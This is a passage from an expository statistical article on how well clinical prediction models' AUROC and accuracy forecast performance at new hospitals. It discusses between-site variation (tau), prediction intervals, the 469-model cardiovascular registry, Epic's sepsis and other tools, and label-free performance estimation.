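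Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, by an amount that depended on both the model and the dataset. Carretero and colleagues averaged accuracy over all strengths of the link, counting both classes equally. By this measure, a model called KEEP scored 85.7% on one breast cancer dataset and 54.8%, close to guessing, on a lymph node dataset. Some of this gap may come from a difference in task difficulty rather than from the signature. Still, a model that resists the signature in one dataset may do badly in another.

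ComBat is a standard statistical correction that removes differences between centres in the average and spread of each feature. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons, possibly because it also removes useful information about the disease.

All the test slides in this experiment came from the same two centres as the training slides. Slides from a new hospital would carry a signature that the model had not linked to any diagnosis in training, and its errors might be different. Checking this requires testing the model on a hospital left out of training.

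### A hard hospital or a failed transfer?

A low score at a held-out hospital can mean that the model did not transfer or that the cases there are hard for any model. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, report the figures needed to tell these explanations apart. They divided each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained a model on each part, and tested each model on both parts. These are the AUROCs for finding tumours on prostate MRI.

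| Training scans | Tested on Siemens scans | Tested on other makers' scans |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 |
| Other makers | 0.657 | 0.692 |

The score of the model trained on Siemens scans fell by 0.286 on the other makers' scans, to no better than guessing. A model trained on the other makers' scans scored only 0.692 on them. By that comparison, about 0.10 of the loss comes from harder scans (or less useful training data) and about 0.19 from training on a different maker's scans.

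Leave-one-hospital-out testing gives only the held-out score, 0.505. By comparing that score with a locally trained model's, a hospital can also see that training on local data could recover 0.19 of the shortfall but not the rest.

Guo and colleagues conclude that changing scanners reduces performance most in MRI, with an average change in AUROC of −0.097, compared with −0.067 for X-rays and −0.02 for CT. The evidence for this ranking is weak because the averages come from so few comparisons. There are only two for X-rays and four for MRI, and one of the MRI comparisons is a loss of 0.286, without which the MRI average would be −0.034. The ± after each AUROC covers only the variation between ten training runs.

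### Four depression sites as a prediction interval

Hasan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *M2LG-DG*, report the spread between sites. Their model uses brain activity scans, age, sex and education to distinguish people with depression from healthy people. The data come from 22 sites in China. They held out four sites, one at a time, and trained on the other 21 each time. They selected the four sites by size before any training, and chose the model's settings without using the held-out site.

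Their average AUROC is 0.695 ± 0.051, where 0.051 is the standard deviation over the four sites. In the table for single sites, the ± means the standard deviation over five training runs. The last column below is an estimate of the sampling error, calculated with a standard formula from the AUROC and the numbers of patients and healthy people. (Those numbers follow from the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the paper.)

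| Site | People | AUROC | Standard deviation over runs | Standard error from sampling people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 0.758 | 0.022 | 0.048 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.684 | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 533 | 0.702 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 21 | 156 | 0.635 | 0.019 | 0.044 |

The standard deviation over sites includes sampling error, so it overstates tau, the standard deviation of the sites' true AUROCs. The observed variance is 0.0026, and sampling error accounts for about 0.0019 of that. The remaining 0.0007 gives a tau of about 0.026, half the reported standard deviation. Four sites with identical true AUROCs could easily have produced results like these.

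The steps used for the six hospitals give a prediction interval. On the logit scale, the mean is 0.831, tau-squared is 0.0147 and the squared standard error of the mean is 0.0148. The table shows how different the same experiment looks depending on how its results are reported.

| Form of report | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Site 20, ± standard deviation over runs | 0.702 ± 0.009 |
| Average, ± standard deviation over sites | 0.695 ± 0.051 |
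| Lowest and highest site | 0.635 to 0.758 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| 95% prediction interval, K − 1 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| 95% prediction interval, K − 2 | 0.52 to 0.83 |

Performance looks precisely known in the first row, but the range in the last row runs from nearly useless to fairly good at a fifth site. The range is wide mostly because there are only four sites, so the obvious way to narrow it would have been to hold out the other 18 as well. Those sites average about 77 people each, which would make their individual scores noisy, but the calculation of tau accounts for that noise.

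AUROC also doesn't show the largest differences between the sites. At Site 9, the model missed 54% of the people with depression and wrongly flagged 15% of the healthy ones. At Site 21, it missed 25% and wrongly flagged 62%, so a clinic using it there would send most healthy people for further assessment. Other methods showed similar patterns at these sites, and Hasan and colleagues attribute these patterns to differences in the people and the scanning.

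At the same four sites, the new method beat its closest rival by 2.2, 2.1, 2.6 and 1.8 points of AUROC. A prediction interval for its lead at a fifth site would run from about 1.1 to 3.3 points, so the new method appears to be better. But the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on such a narrow interval, because the leads are surprisingly even. The variation in each method's results between training runs should alone have made the leads differ by more than two points from site to site, unless the two methods' results rose and fell together.

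### High AUROCs and lower accuracies in autism screening

The difference between ranking people well and classifying them correctly also appears in a study with much higher scores. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*, trained a model to recognise autism from videos of children interacting with an adult. They tested it on six groups of children from sites that had supplied no training data. AUROC ranged from 0.926 to 0.991 (mean 0.961), and accuracy from 0.783 to 0.899 (mean 0.844).

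The accuracies were probably lower than a reader would expect from the AUROCs alone. If the model's scores followed normal curves of equal width in two equally large groups of children, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 0.89 at an AUROC of 0.961 and about 0.95 at an AUROC of 0.991. No test group's accuracy exceeded 0.899. The threshold was probably wrong for some groups. In the group with the lowest AUROC, about three in ten of the children flagged as autistic were not autistic. A new site could correct the threshold, but it would first have to collect local data.

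Each test group combined several randomly chosen sites, because some of the 27 sites had only autistic children or only typically developing ones. Combining sites makes accuracy look steadier than it is across single sites. If each group combines four sites of equal size, the standard deviation of true accuracy between groups is half that between sites. With the reported standard deviation of 0.042, accuracy in a seventh group of similar size could still be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96.

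Combining sites also brings back the problem with pooled AUROC. The model can't have learned the autism rate at a new site, but its AUROC could still be inflated if sites with only autistic children had something in common, such as the way staff talk to the children. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by blacking out everything in the video except the people.

The held-out test also covers only the easier task, distinguishing autism from typical development. In cross-validation, which put children from the same sites in both the training and test data, the AUROC was 0.953 for that task but 0.719 for distinguishing autism from other developmental disorders. Many children at a specialist clinic have one of those other disorders, so the clinic would learn little from the figure of 0.961.

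### Emergency surgery at seven centres

A simple statistical model gives the clearest contrast between two forms of report. In *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, Kokkinakis, Kritsotakis and colleagues (2023) used six facts known before emergency abdominal surgery to predict serious complications in 633 patients at 11 centres in Greece and Cyprus. Of these patients, 175 had complications.

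Kokkinakis and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 in their abstract, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.81. To estimate how the same training procedure would perform at a new centre, they held out each of the seven centres with at least 50 patients in turn and combined the results in a random-effects meta-analysis. The 95% prediction interval, which appears in the body of the article but not in the abstract, ran from 0.64 to 0.93.

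The prediction interval is more than 14 times as wide as the confidence interval, but that comparison exaggerates the role of differences between centres. The published confidence interval seems to leave out much of the uncertainty, because with 175 complications among 633 patients, sampling error alone should give an interval of about 0.76 to 0.84. The prediction interval is about three and a half times as wide as that. Some of the prediction interval's width also comes from having only seven centres, since a centre with 50 patients would have had about 14 complications, too few for a precise AUROC.

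Kokkinakis and colleagues describe the model's ability to rank patients in new centres as robust. That is generous, because the interval reaches down to 0.64, although the data do not show that any centre would score so low. They are more cautious about calibration, which varied more between centres, and expect that some hospitals will have to adjust the predicted risks to their own patients. Ten of the 11 centres were large referral hospitals, so even this wide interval for ranking may not apply to small local hospitals.

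## Which summary has forecast performance at the next site?

The interval of 0.64 to 0.93 for the emergency surgery model forecasts its performance at one more centre. A result from that centre could not show whether the forecasting method works, because a correct 95% interval misses one time in 20. Checking the method requires many models, each tested at several sites. The largest such check covers 469 heart and stroke models, and its results favour intervals that take their tau from other models. Such an interval can still fail when the first results come from the developer's own sites, as happened with hospital software from Epic Systems.

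### How to test a summary fairly

The basic procedure is to hide one site's result, calculate a summary from the remaining sites, and compare the two. The whole site has to be hidden, because a random share of patients would come from the same hospitals as the rest. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, argues that random splitting should be abolished and that large samples should be used to study how performance varies between settings.

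A summary can then earn three scores:

- **Error in level** is the typical distance between the forecast and the hidden result. The site average and the median are natural forecasts of level, but the worst-site score is not.
- **Coverage** is the share of hidden results that fall inside the interval, or above the bound if the forecast is a lower bound. An interval from 0 to 1 has perfect coverage, so its width matters too.
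- **Failure prediction** compares the forecast probability of failure with what happened. The Brier score does this by averaging (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The hidden result contains sampling error of its own, which a forecast of true performance does not allow for. A fair test therefore adds the hidden site's sampling variance to the interval:

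average ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ² + sampling variance at the hidden site)

Hiding each site of a single model in turn is not enough to show which summary forecasts performance at the next site. As with the four mental-workload tasks, exactly one of nine hospitals will score below the lowest of the others, so the worst-site score always gets a coverage of 8/9. The forecast risk of failure is also always lower for the hospitals where the model failed. If it failed at three of the nine, hiding one of those three leaves two failures among eight, a forecast risk of 25%, while hiding a hospital where it succeeded leaves three among eight, or 37.5%.

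Forecasting later sites from earlier ones avoids the first problem and is closer to the position of a buyer, who has only past results. Using many models reduces the second problem, because some models fail much more often than others.

### A test on 469 cardiovascular models

In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues measured error in level and coverage for a large collection of models. They first released the work as a preprint, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024). Their data come from a Tufts Medical Center registry of models that predict outcomes for people with or at risk of cardiovascular disease. The registry covers models published between 1990 and March 2015 and lists the later studies that tested each one in a new population. A "site" here is therefore a published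 study, and studies may differ in their definitions and measurements as well as their patients.

The 469 models had 1,603 external tests between them, but more than half of the models (239) had only one, and just 69 had five or more.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated that tau, on the AUROC scale, has a mean of 0.055 across models and a standard deviation of 0.015. A model with an average AUROC of 0.70 will therefore range from about 0.60 to 0.80 between settings.

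They then used a model's first one to five test results to forecast the next one, and checked whether the measured AUROC fell inside the forecast's 95% interval. The five methods they compared differ mainly in where tau comes from.

| Method | Source of tau | Coverage after one test | Coverage after five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect | Assumed to be zero | Far too low | Still too low |
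| Random-effects | This model's own tests | Far too low | Close to 95% |
| Random-effects, set tau | 0.055 for every model | Close to 95% | Close to 95% |
| Bayesian, one prior | Own tests and the other models | Close to 95% | Close to 95% |
| Bayesian, two priors | Own tests and the other models | Close to 95% | Close to 95% |

A prior is a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the analyst looks at the model's own results. The last method uses one prior for tau and another, with a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.07, for the model's average AUROC.

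Suppose tau is 0.055 and both the first test and the next one have a standard error of 0.025. By a rough calculation, an interval that assumes a tau of zero would contain the next result about 58% of the time. With standard errors of 0.04, this rises to about 75%, because less precise tests give wider intervals.

The differences in level were smaller, with a typical error of around 0.1 for all five methods. The fixed-effect average did relatively badly because it gives large studies too much weight, which is some evidence for preferring a site average to a pooled one when forecasting a new site. After one test, the method with two priors had a typical error about 0.01 lower than the others, because it pulls an unusually high or low first result towards the average for all models. This advantage shrank as tests accumulated.

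### Why estimates of tau collapse to zero

After one test, software sets tau to zero. After two, the usual estimate is often zero as well. Suppose a model has AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.77 at two hospitals, each with a standard error of 0.04. The variance of the two figures is 0.05²/2, or 0.00125. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of 0.04², or 0.0016. Subtracting this from the observed variance gives a negative number, and since a variance can't be negative, tau-squared is estimated as zero.

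This happens often even when hospitals do differ. The table shows how often it would happen if the true tau were 0.055 and every site had a standard error of 0.04.

| Sites tested | Chance that the estimate of tau is zero |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 4% |

An estimate of zero for tau means only that chance could explain the observed differences, but the calculation then treats the hospitals as identical. For the two hospitals above, this gives an interval of 0.69 to 0.80 for the next hospital. Setting tau to 0.055 instead widens the interval to 0.60 to 0.89.

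The random-effects intervals in this comparison used a multiplier of 1.96 regardless of the number of tests. The larger multipliers that Cochrane recommends would have raised coverage, but with so few sites they would also have made the intervals much wider. For the same two hospitals, the interval would run from 0.39 to above 1, which is too wide to help a buyer either.

Using information from other models avoids this choice. Each of the 230 models with at least two tests provides little information about its own tau, but together they show how much two tests of the same model typically differ. Subtracting the sampling error from that difference gives a typical tau. In the fitted distribution, 95% of models have a tau between about 0.03 and 0.09, so a tau near zero is implausible even before a model is tested. The interval depends almost entirely on this distribution for a model with one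 test, and mostly on the model's own results for a model with 50.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues appear to have fitted the priors once, to all 469 models, so the hidden results influenced the forecasts. With only four parameters fitted to 1,603 results, the effect on coverage should be small. But fitting the priors to every model means the test does not show whether they would work for other kinds of model. Coverage near 95% is also an average over models, so the interval can still be too narrow for an unusually unstable model.

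### CRUSADE and EuroSCORE

CRUSADE, a score for the risk of major bleeding after a type of heart attack, is one of the unstable ones. Its first external test, in 2010, gave an AUROC of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). The next eight results were 0.61 in 2011; 0.69 and 0.51 in 2014; 0.79, 0.71, 0.60 and 0.81 in 2015; and 0.64 in 2017.

After all nine tests, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated the average at 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76. This interval was entirely below the one from the first test. Tau was 0.09, and the prediction interval was 0.50 to 0.89.

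The next table applies three of the methods to the first result alone. The last row fixes tau at its average of 0.057. The last column allows for sampling error in the later studies.

| Method | 95% interval after the first test | Forecast chance of an AUROC below 0.70 | Later results outside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau of zero | 0.77 to 0.87 | Under 0.01% | 6 of 8 |
| Tau of 0.055 | 0.66 to 0.98 | 7% | 4 of 8 |
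| Priors for tau and the average | 0.64 to 0.92 | 14% | 2 or 3 of 8 |

Five of the eight later AUROCs were below 0.70, so even the best of these forecasts was too optimistic. The first result was the highest of the nine, and CRUSADE's tau is at the top of the range that is plausible under the prior. The eight hits or misses in each row also all depend on the same first result, so they are more like one unlucky forecast than eight separate failures.

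The worst-site score also forecast poorly at first, since all eight results after the initial 0.82 were lower. Two of those eight set new lows, 0.61 and 0.51, which is close to the average of 1.8 that the 1/(*K* + 1) rule predicts. The first four studies had a lowest score of 0.51 and an average of 0.66. The remaining five had a lowest score of 0.60 and an average of 0.71.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, has had 83 external tests. Van Leeuwen and colleagues recalculated the intervals for its AUROC after each one. After about 50 tests, the fixed-effect interval had almost no width, as if the AUROC at the next hospital were known exactly. The random-effects prediction interval fluctuated at first because the early estimates of τ were noisy, and then settled. With enough tests, its width approaches 2 × 1.96 × τ, or about 0.20 when τ is 0.05.

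### Epic's tools at later hospitals

The registry holds mostly older and simpler models. Epic's tools run inside the record systems of many hospitals, and Epic gives customers AUROCs from the few sites where it tested them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathers 22 external studies published up to August 2025 and lists every result, so readers can check how well the results from Epic's early sites would have predicted those at later ones.

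The table covers the four tools for which Epic's figures include an interval. The last column counts the results inside a wider interval, Epic's average ± 1.96 × 0.055 × √(1 + 1/number of Epic's sites), where 0.055 is the tau from the cardiovascular models. Epic gave no average for the sepsis model, so the calculation uses the midpoint of Epic's interval instead.

| Tool | Epic's sites | Epic's interval | Average elsewhere | Results elsewhere | Inside Epic's interval | Inside the wider interval |
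|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 3 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.79 | 15, from 0.63 to 0.85 | 11 | 14 |
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 3 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 11, from 0.54 to 0.72 | 0 | 5 |
| Unplanned readmission | 1 | 0.73 to 0.74 | 0.70 | 7, from 0.51 to 0.76 | 0 | 6 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.76 | 3, from 0.71 to 0.82 | 0 | 1 |

Epic's intervals contained 11 of the 36 later results, or 31%. They are confidence intervals, which aren't designed to contain the results of single hospitals, but a customer had little else to base a forecast on. Widening the intervals to include a realistic tau, the standard deviation between sites, raises the count to 26, or 72%.

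That is still well short of 95%, and all ten misses fall below the interval. A wrong tau would cause misses in both directions, so the more likely problem is that Epic's averages were too high as forecasts for other places. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that AUROCs in the registry were also systematically higher in the development data than in later tests. A forecast based on a developer's own sites therefore needs a lower centre as well as a wider interval.

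Four of the ten misses come from special groups of patients: people with COVID-19, people receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, and two groups with cancer. In those cases, both the hospital and the kind of patient changed. The other six all come from the sepsis model.

For the Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, Epic's average of 0.80 was an excellent forecast of the later average, but it gave no indication that one hospital would have an AUROC of 0.72. The End-of-Life Care Index is more worrying because its AUROCs at Epic's three sites were almost identical. An analyst would have estimated tau at about zero and expected nearly the same AUROC everywhere, yet all three later results were at least 0.07 lower.

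Patel and colleagues conclude that Epic's figures overestimate performance for its sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care tools. The evidence on readmission is weak because the two confidence intervals, 0.73 to 0.74 and 0.68 to 0.73, touch after rounding, and the later average includes the 0.51 from patients on home antibiotics. The single external study of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care found 0.89, compared with Epic's 0.90.

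They report an I² of at least 93% for all five tools they pooled but give no tau. Subtracting sampling error from the variance of the listed results, as was done for the six invented hospitals, gives a tau of about 0.055 for the Deterioration Index and 0.063 for the sepsis model. Both are close to the average for the cardiovascular models, which suggests the prior for tau may be useful well beyond the registry it came from.

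### What went wrong with the sepsis forecast

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, and all 11 later results were below 0.76. If 0.76 was the lowest of Epic's three sites and all 14 results were exchangeable, the chance of all 11 later results falling below Epic's three would be 1 in 364. But nine of the later results come from one hospital network and the other two from the University of Michigan. Counting them as two sites raises the chance to 1 in 10, which is only suggestive.

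The early and late results also may not measure the same thing. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the Michigan researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition his team considered imprecise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the performance of another, locally trained sepsis model varied substantially with the definition. No summary of the results from Epic's three sites could have accounted for a change in how sepsis was defined.

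Epic's second version did better. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it at three sites, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four health systems. Of these four, one is within Epic's range, two are above it and one is below it. One in four below the range is the average expected under the 1/(*K* + 1) rule. The wider interval, 0.72 to 0.97, contains all four. However, all four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so this was an easier test than version 1's.

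Version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems. The highest is above every value in Patel and colleagues' list, which is another sign that the list understates how much version 1 varied.

The scoring method can affect measured performance more than the choice of hospital does. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local tuning in a network of three hospitals near Boston. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When they used one score per hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.86, in line with Epic's figures. That score was the highest from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else.

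They then evaluated the model hour by hour, checking whether its recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62. The forecast for the other measure was accurate, but a hospital that expected each alert to separate patients with an AUROC of 0.86 would be badly misled.

### Nine hospitals, hidden one at a time

Data from the nine-hospital network allow a small side-by-side test of several summaries. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) ran version 1 on more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the AUROC for each hospital from the Lyons team: 0.54, 0.56, 0.72, 0.69, 0.70, 0.69, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.72. Sampling error is negligible because even the smallest hospital had about 34,000 encounters.

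In the table, each hospital's AUROC is forecast from the other eight. The prediction bound is the one-sided 90% bound from a *t* distribution, calculated here on the AUROC scale.

| Forecast from the other eight | Typical error | Hidden hospitals below the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Site average | 0.073 | 3 of 9 |
| Median | 0.077 | 4 of 9 |
| Average weighted by patients | 0.081 | 3 of 9 |
| 90% prediction bound | 0.130 | 2 of 9 |
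| Lowest score | 0.131 | 1 of 9 |

The site average best forecasts the level of performance at the next site. Weighting by patients does worse because the largest hospital, with 29% of the encounters, had the lowest AUROC. The margins are small and come from one model, but they agree with the result from the cardiovascular registry.

The prediction bound and the lowest score are nearly the same forecast here because, by the 1/(*K* + 1) rule, the lowest of eight scores is close to a 90% bound. The two would separate with more sites. The bound missed two times out of nine, when one miss would be typical, but the difference could easily be chance.

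The 95% confidence interval for the average AUROC of the other eight hospitals contained the hidden hospital's AUROC in only four of nine cases, and in a fifth the AUROC fell on the boundary. The 95% prediction interval contained it in all nine cases but was about 0.33 wide.

None of these summaries shows which hospital will do badly. Lyons and colleagues looked for hospital characteristics that might predict this. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. Across the nine hospitals, the correlation between the sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80. Two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12% and AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 account for most of that correlation.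 Without them it is −0.2, so the sepsis rate would not have helped much in ranking the other seven.

### Which summary predicts failure?

Van Leeuwen and colleagues did not test a worst-site score or a quantile, and did not score forecasts of failure. Patel and colleagues compared averages. Their results are still indirectly relevant because they show how much models differ in average performance and in tau.

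In the registry, the models' average AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.07, and tau was mostly between 0.03 and 0.09. The next table gives the chance that a model's AUROC in a new setting is below 0.70, for models whose average is one standard deviation below the registry's mean, at the mean, or one standard deviation above it. It assumes that a model's AUROC is normally distributed across settings and treats the average and tau as known.

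| Average AUROC | Tau of 0.03 | Tau of 0.055 | Tau of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 91% | 77% | 67% |
| 0.73 | 16% | 29% | 37% |
| 0.80 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 13% |

The risk changes far more with the average (down a column) than with tau (along a row). A buyer who wants to know which of several cardiovascular models is most likely to fail should therefore look at their averages first. To forecast the probability of failure, the buyer also needs tau. For a model with an average of 0.80, the risk is almost zero when tau is 0.03 and one in eight when tau is 0.09.

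The worst-site score mixes information about a model's average performance with information about its variation between sites (tau), and adds noise. If tau were the same for every model, variation were normal and the sites were equally precise, the lowest score would add nothing to a forecast based on the average. Since tau does vary, a very low score is some evidence that a model is unstable, but with two or three sites it is weak evidence. A 10th percentile estimated only from a model's own sites has the same weakness. A percentile calculated from the model's average and a tau estimated from similar models should forecast better. Van Leeuwen and colleagues' coverage results support this indirectly, since their intervals are built in the same way.

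This ordering depends on tau being fairly similar across models. It may not hold for neural networks that can fail in one setting and work in the rest, as the mental workload network did when its AUROC fell to 0.41 on driving. If only some models fail this way, a single very low score could be a better warning than the average.

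## When do results from past sites fail to forecast a new one?

Every forecast so far assumes that the next hospital comes from the same population as the tested ones. The intervals that van Leeuwen and colleagues tested contained close to 95% of later results, but those results also came from published studies. A hospital where nobody would publish a test is outside that population, so the intervals may not be as reliable there.

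### Which hospitals take part

Hospitals usually join a study because they have research staff, usable records or a colleague on the team. If the model also works better at such hospitals, a forecast based on them will be too high for the rest. Suppose typical accuracy is 0.86 at the six invented hospitals and 0.79 at hospitals that never join studies, with the same spread. The chance of an accuracy below 0.80 is then about 54% at a hospital that never joins, while the forecast from the six is 24%. Recruiting more hospitals that volunteer would narrow the interval but leave it centred too high.

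Researchers also drop sites before they calculate anything. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, had data from 46 Alzheimer's research centres for predicting progression to dementia, but analysed only the ten largest. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, present software for measuring differences between datasets and apply it to types of health institution in Mexico's COVID-19 registry. They left institutions out of the performance test if they had very little data or if almost every case was positive. The two most unusual types each had one of these problems, so the test probably omitted some of the places where a model from elsewhere was most likely to fail.

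Benchmarks can err in the other direction, as WILDS probably does by including only shifts that cause a substantial loss.

In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) use the term "validation gap" for the difference between the setting where a model is tested and the setting where people will use it. They read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include external validation. Fifty specifically described the kind of new setting the test was meant to represent, 23 described it vaguely, and 17 only discussed external validation as future work. Without a description of that setting, a hospital can't judge whether it resembles the hospitals in the test.

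### What changes after the test

Data from a new site also come from a later time than data from the tested ones. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied more than 2.5 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025, using dispatchers' notes to predict whether a patient's life was at risk. At the end of 2014 the service changed its protocols and its record-storage system. Models trained only on the earliest notes did worst in later years. The region stayed the same, so tests in many places during 2014 would not have revealed the problem.

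Developers may also retrain the model. Alpers and Westphal point out that the delay between training and use grows every year for a fixed model, but stays constant for one that developers retrain annually on the latest ten years of data. As with leave-one-hospital-out testing, the version a hospital receives may then be untested. Performance can change a lot between versions. For example, the second version of Epic's sepsis model did much better than the first after local tuning.

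Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors respond to a warning and prevent the complication, the records will show a false alarm. Results from a hospital that uses the model are then not comparable with results from hospitals that only tested it on old records, even if their patients are identical.

### When site features narrow the interval

An analyst can relate performance to features of the sites, such as scanner, disease rate or patients' ages, and make a separate forecast for each kind of site. How much this helps depends on the share of the between-site variance that the features explain:

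remaining tau = tau × √(1 − share explained)

The cardiovascular models typically have a tau of 0.055. A feature that explains a quarter of the variance reduces tau to 0.048, which narrows the interval by only 13%. Features would have to explain three quarters of the variance to halve the interval's width.

Known features often explain much less. The review *Prognostic risk models for incident hypertension* pooled external tests of the Framingham model for predicting high blood pressure. The AUROCs ranged from 0.537 to 0.84, while the article that introduced the model gave a confidence interval of 0.733 to 0.803. Age at the start of the study was the only feature significantly related to the results. The review suggests that the rest of the variation had more to do with other characteristics of the cohorts or with how they recorded data, and a buyer may be unable to look these up.

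With few sites, the opposite error is easy to make. Suppose Hospital F is the only one of the six with an old scanner. An analyst who puts F in its own category gets a prediction interval of 0.74 to 0.95 for hospitals with new scanners, compared with the original 0.55 to 0.97. But F is also the smallest hospital, and it may be the only rural one or the only one with a particular laboratory. Separating F by any of these features would give the same narrow interval, and the six scores aren't enough to tell which feature explains F's low score. Stronger evidence for the scanner would be that rescanning F's patients on a newer machine corrected most of the errors.

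More flexible methods still need an assumption about the new site. *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (Shi, Imai and Zhang, 2026) uses features of past studies to predict a whole relationship in a new population, such as how a treatment's effect varies with age. The method also gives a conformal prediction interval, but its guarantee requires the new study to be exchangeable with the old ones, so it does not apply to a hospital with a scanner that none of the tested hospitals had.

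### Do similar sites give better forecasts?

The evidence for giving more weight to results from hospitals that resemble the new one is mixed, and weaker than the papers' summaries suggest.

Bayly and colleagues built separate prediction models at each centre and others on the pooled data, then combined them with weights. When they had a small sample from the new centre, they chose the weights that worked best on it. The share of participants who progressed to dementia ranged from 12.3% to 43.8% across the ten centres. With up to 100 local participants, the weighted combination had a lower prediction error than a standard pooled model at six of the ten centres. Without local data it did no better than the pooled model, and in simulations with large differences between centres it did worse.

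They report that the method did best where the data included a closely matching centre, but the four centres they name don't show this pattern. The method helped one of the two centres with close matches (Site A) and one of the two isolated centres (Site B). It did not help Site F, which was isolated, or Site G, which had the closest match of all. Their distance measure also compares how age, education and other predictors relate to dementia at each centre, so nobody could calculate it for a new centre before collecting outcomes there.

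*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared a random forest and a logistic regression on each of 156 subgroups of intensive-care patients. The difference in AUROC between the two models had a correlation of only −0.138 with a measure of distributional distance. This gives little reason to expect the two models to disagree more on unusual patients, but it doesn't measure how much either model's performance drops at an unfamiliar hospital.

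A more basic reason to expect distances to forecast poorly is that a distance between two sets of records counts every difference, including those that do not affect the model or that make its task easier. In the Valencian emergency calls, the notes changed noticeably at the end of 2014 and again in March 2020, but the models did unusually well on calls from 2020, whichever years they had been trained on. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute this to a less varied mix of emergencies during lockdown. An alarm based on distance could have gone off for both changes.

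### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital can run a model on its patients long before it knows their diagnoses. Several methods try to estimate the model's accuracy from its outputs alone. The simplest averages the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model makes three predictions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it should get 2.4 of them right on average, an estimated accuracy of 0.80. Most methods first adjust the confidences to match the model's accuracy on labelled data from the original hospital.

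Another approach reweights the original patients to resemble those at the new site. El-Hay and Yanover do this in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, using only summary statistics from the new site, which hospitals can share more easily than records. In a later test, *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, El-Hay, Reps and Yanover report that 95% of the errors in estimated AUROC were no larger than 0.03. That is well below the typical tau of 0.055, so estimates this accurate would improve on the average of past sites.

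Results for medical images are less encouraging. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained models on three collections of chest X-rays and estimated each model's accuracy on all three. The estimates were off by an average of 0.007 on new images from the collection the model was trained on, and by 0.05 on images from the other two. Every method they tried had problems when they varied the share of patients with disease.

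*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of several methods on three classification tasks. One task used skin-lesion images from seven outside institutions, and the other two used everyday photographs with artificial distortions.

| Measure estimated without labels | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
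| Accuracy | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 15.8 |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) | 24.1 |

An error of 3 points in accuracy would be good enough for many purposes, but 16 points in sensitivity would not. The AUROC error is also large compared with the error from using past results. With a tau of 0.055, predicting a model's known average at every new site would be off by about 4.4 points on average. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a label-free estimate of AUROC is not necessarily better than the site average.

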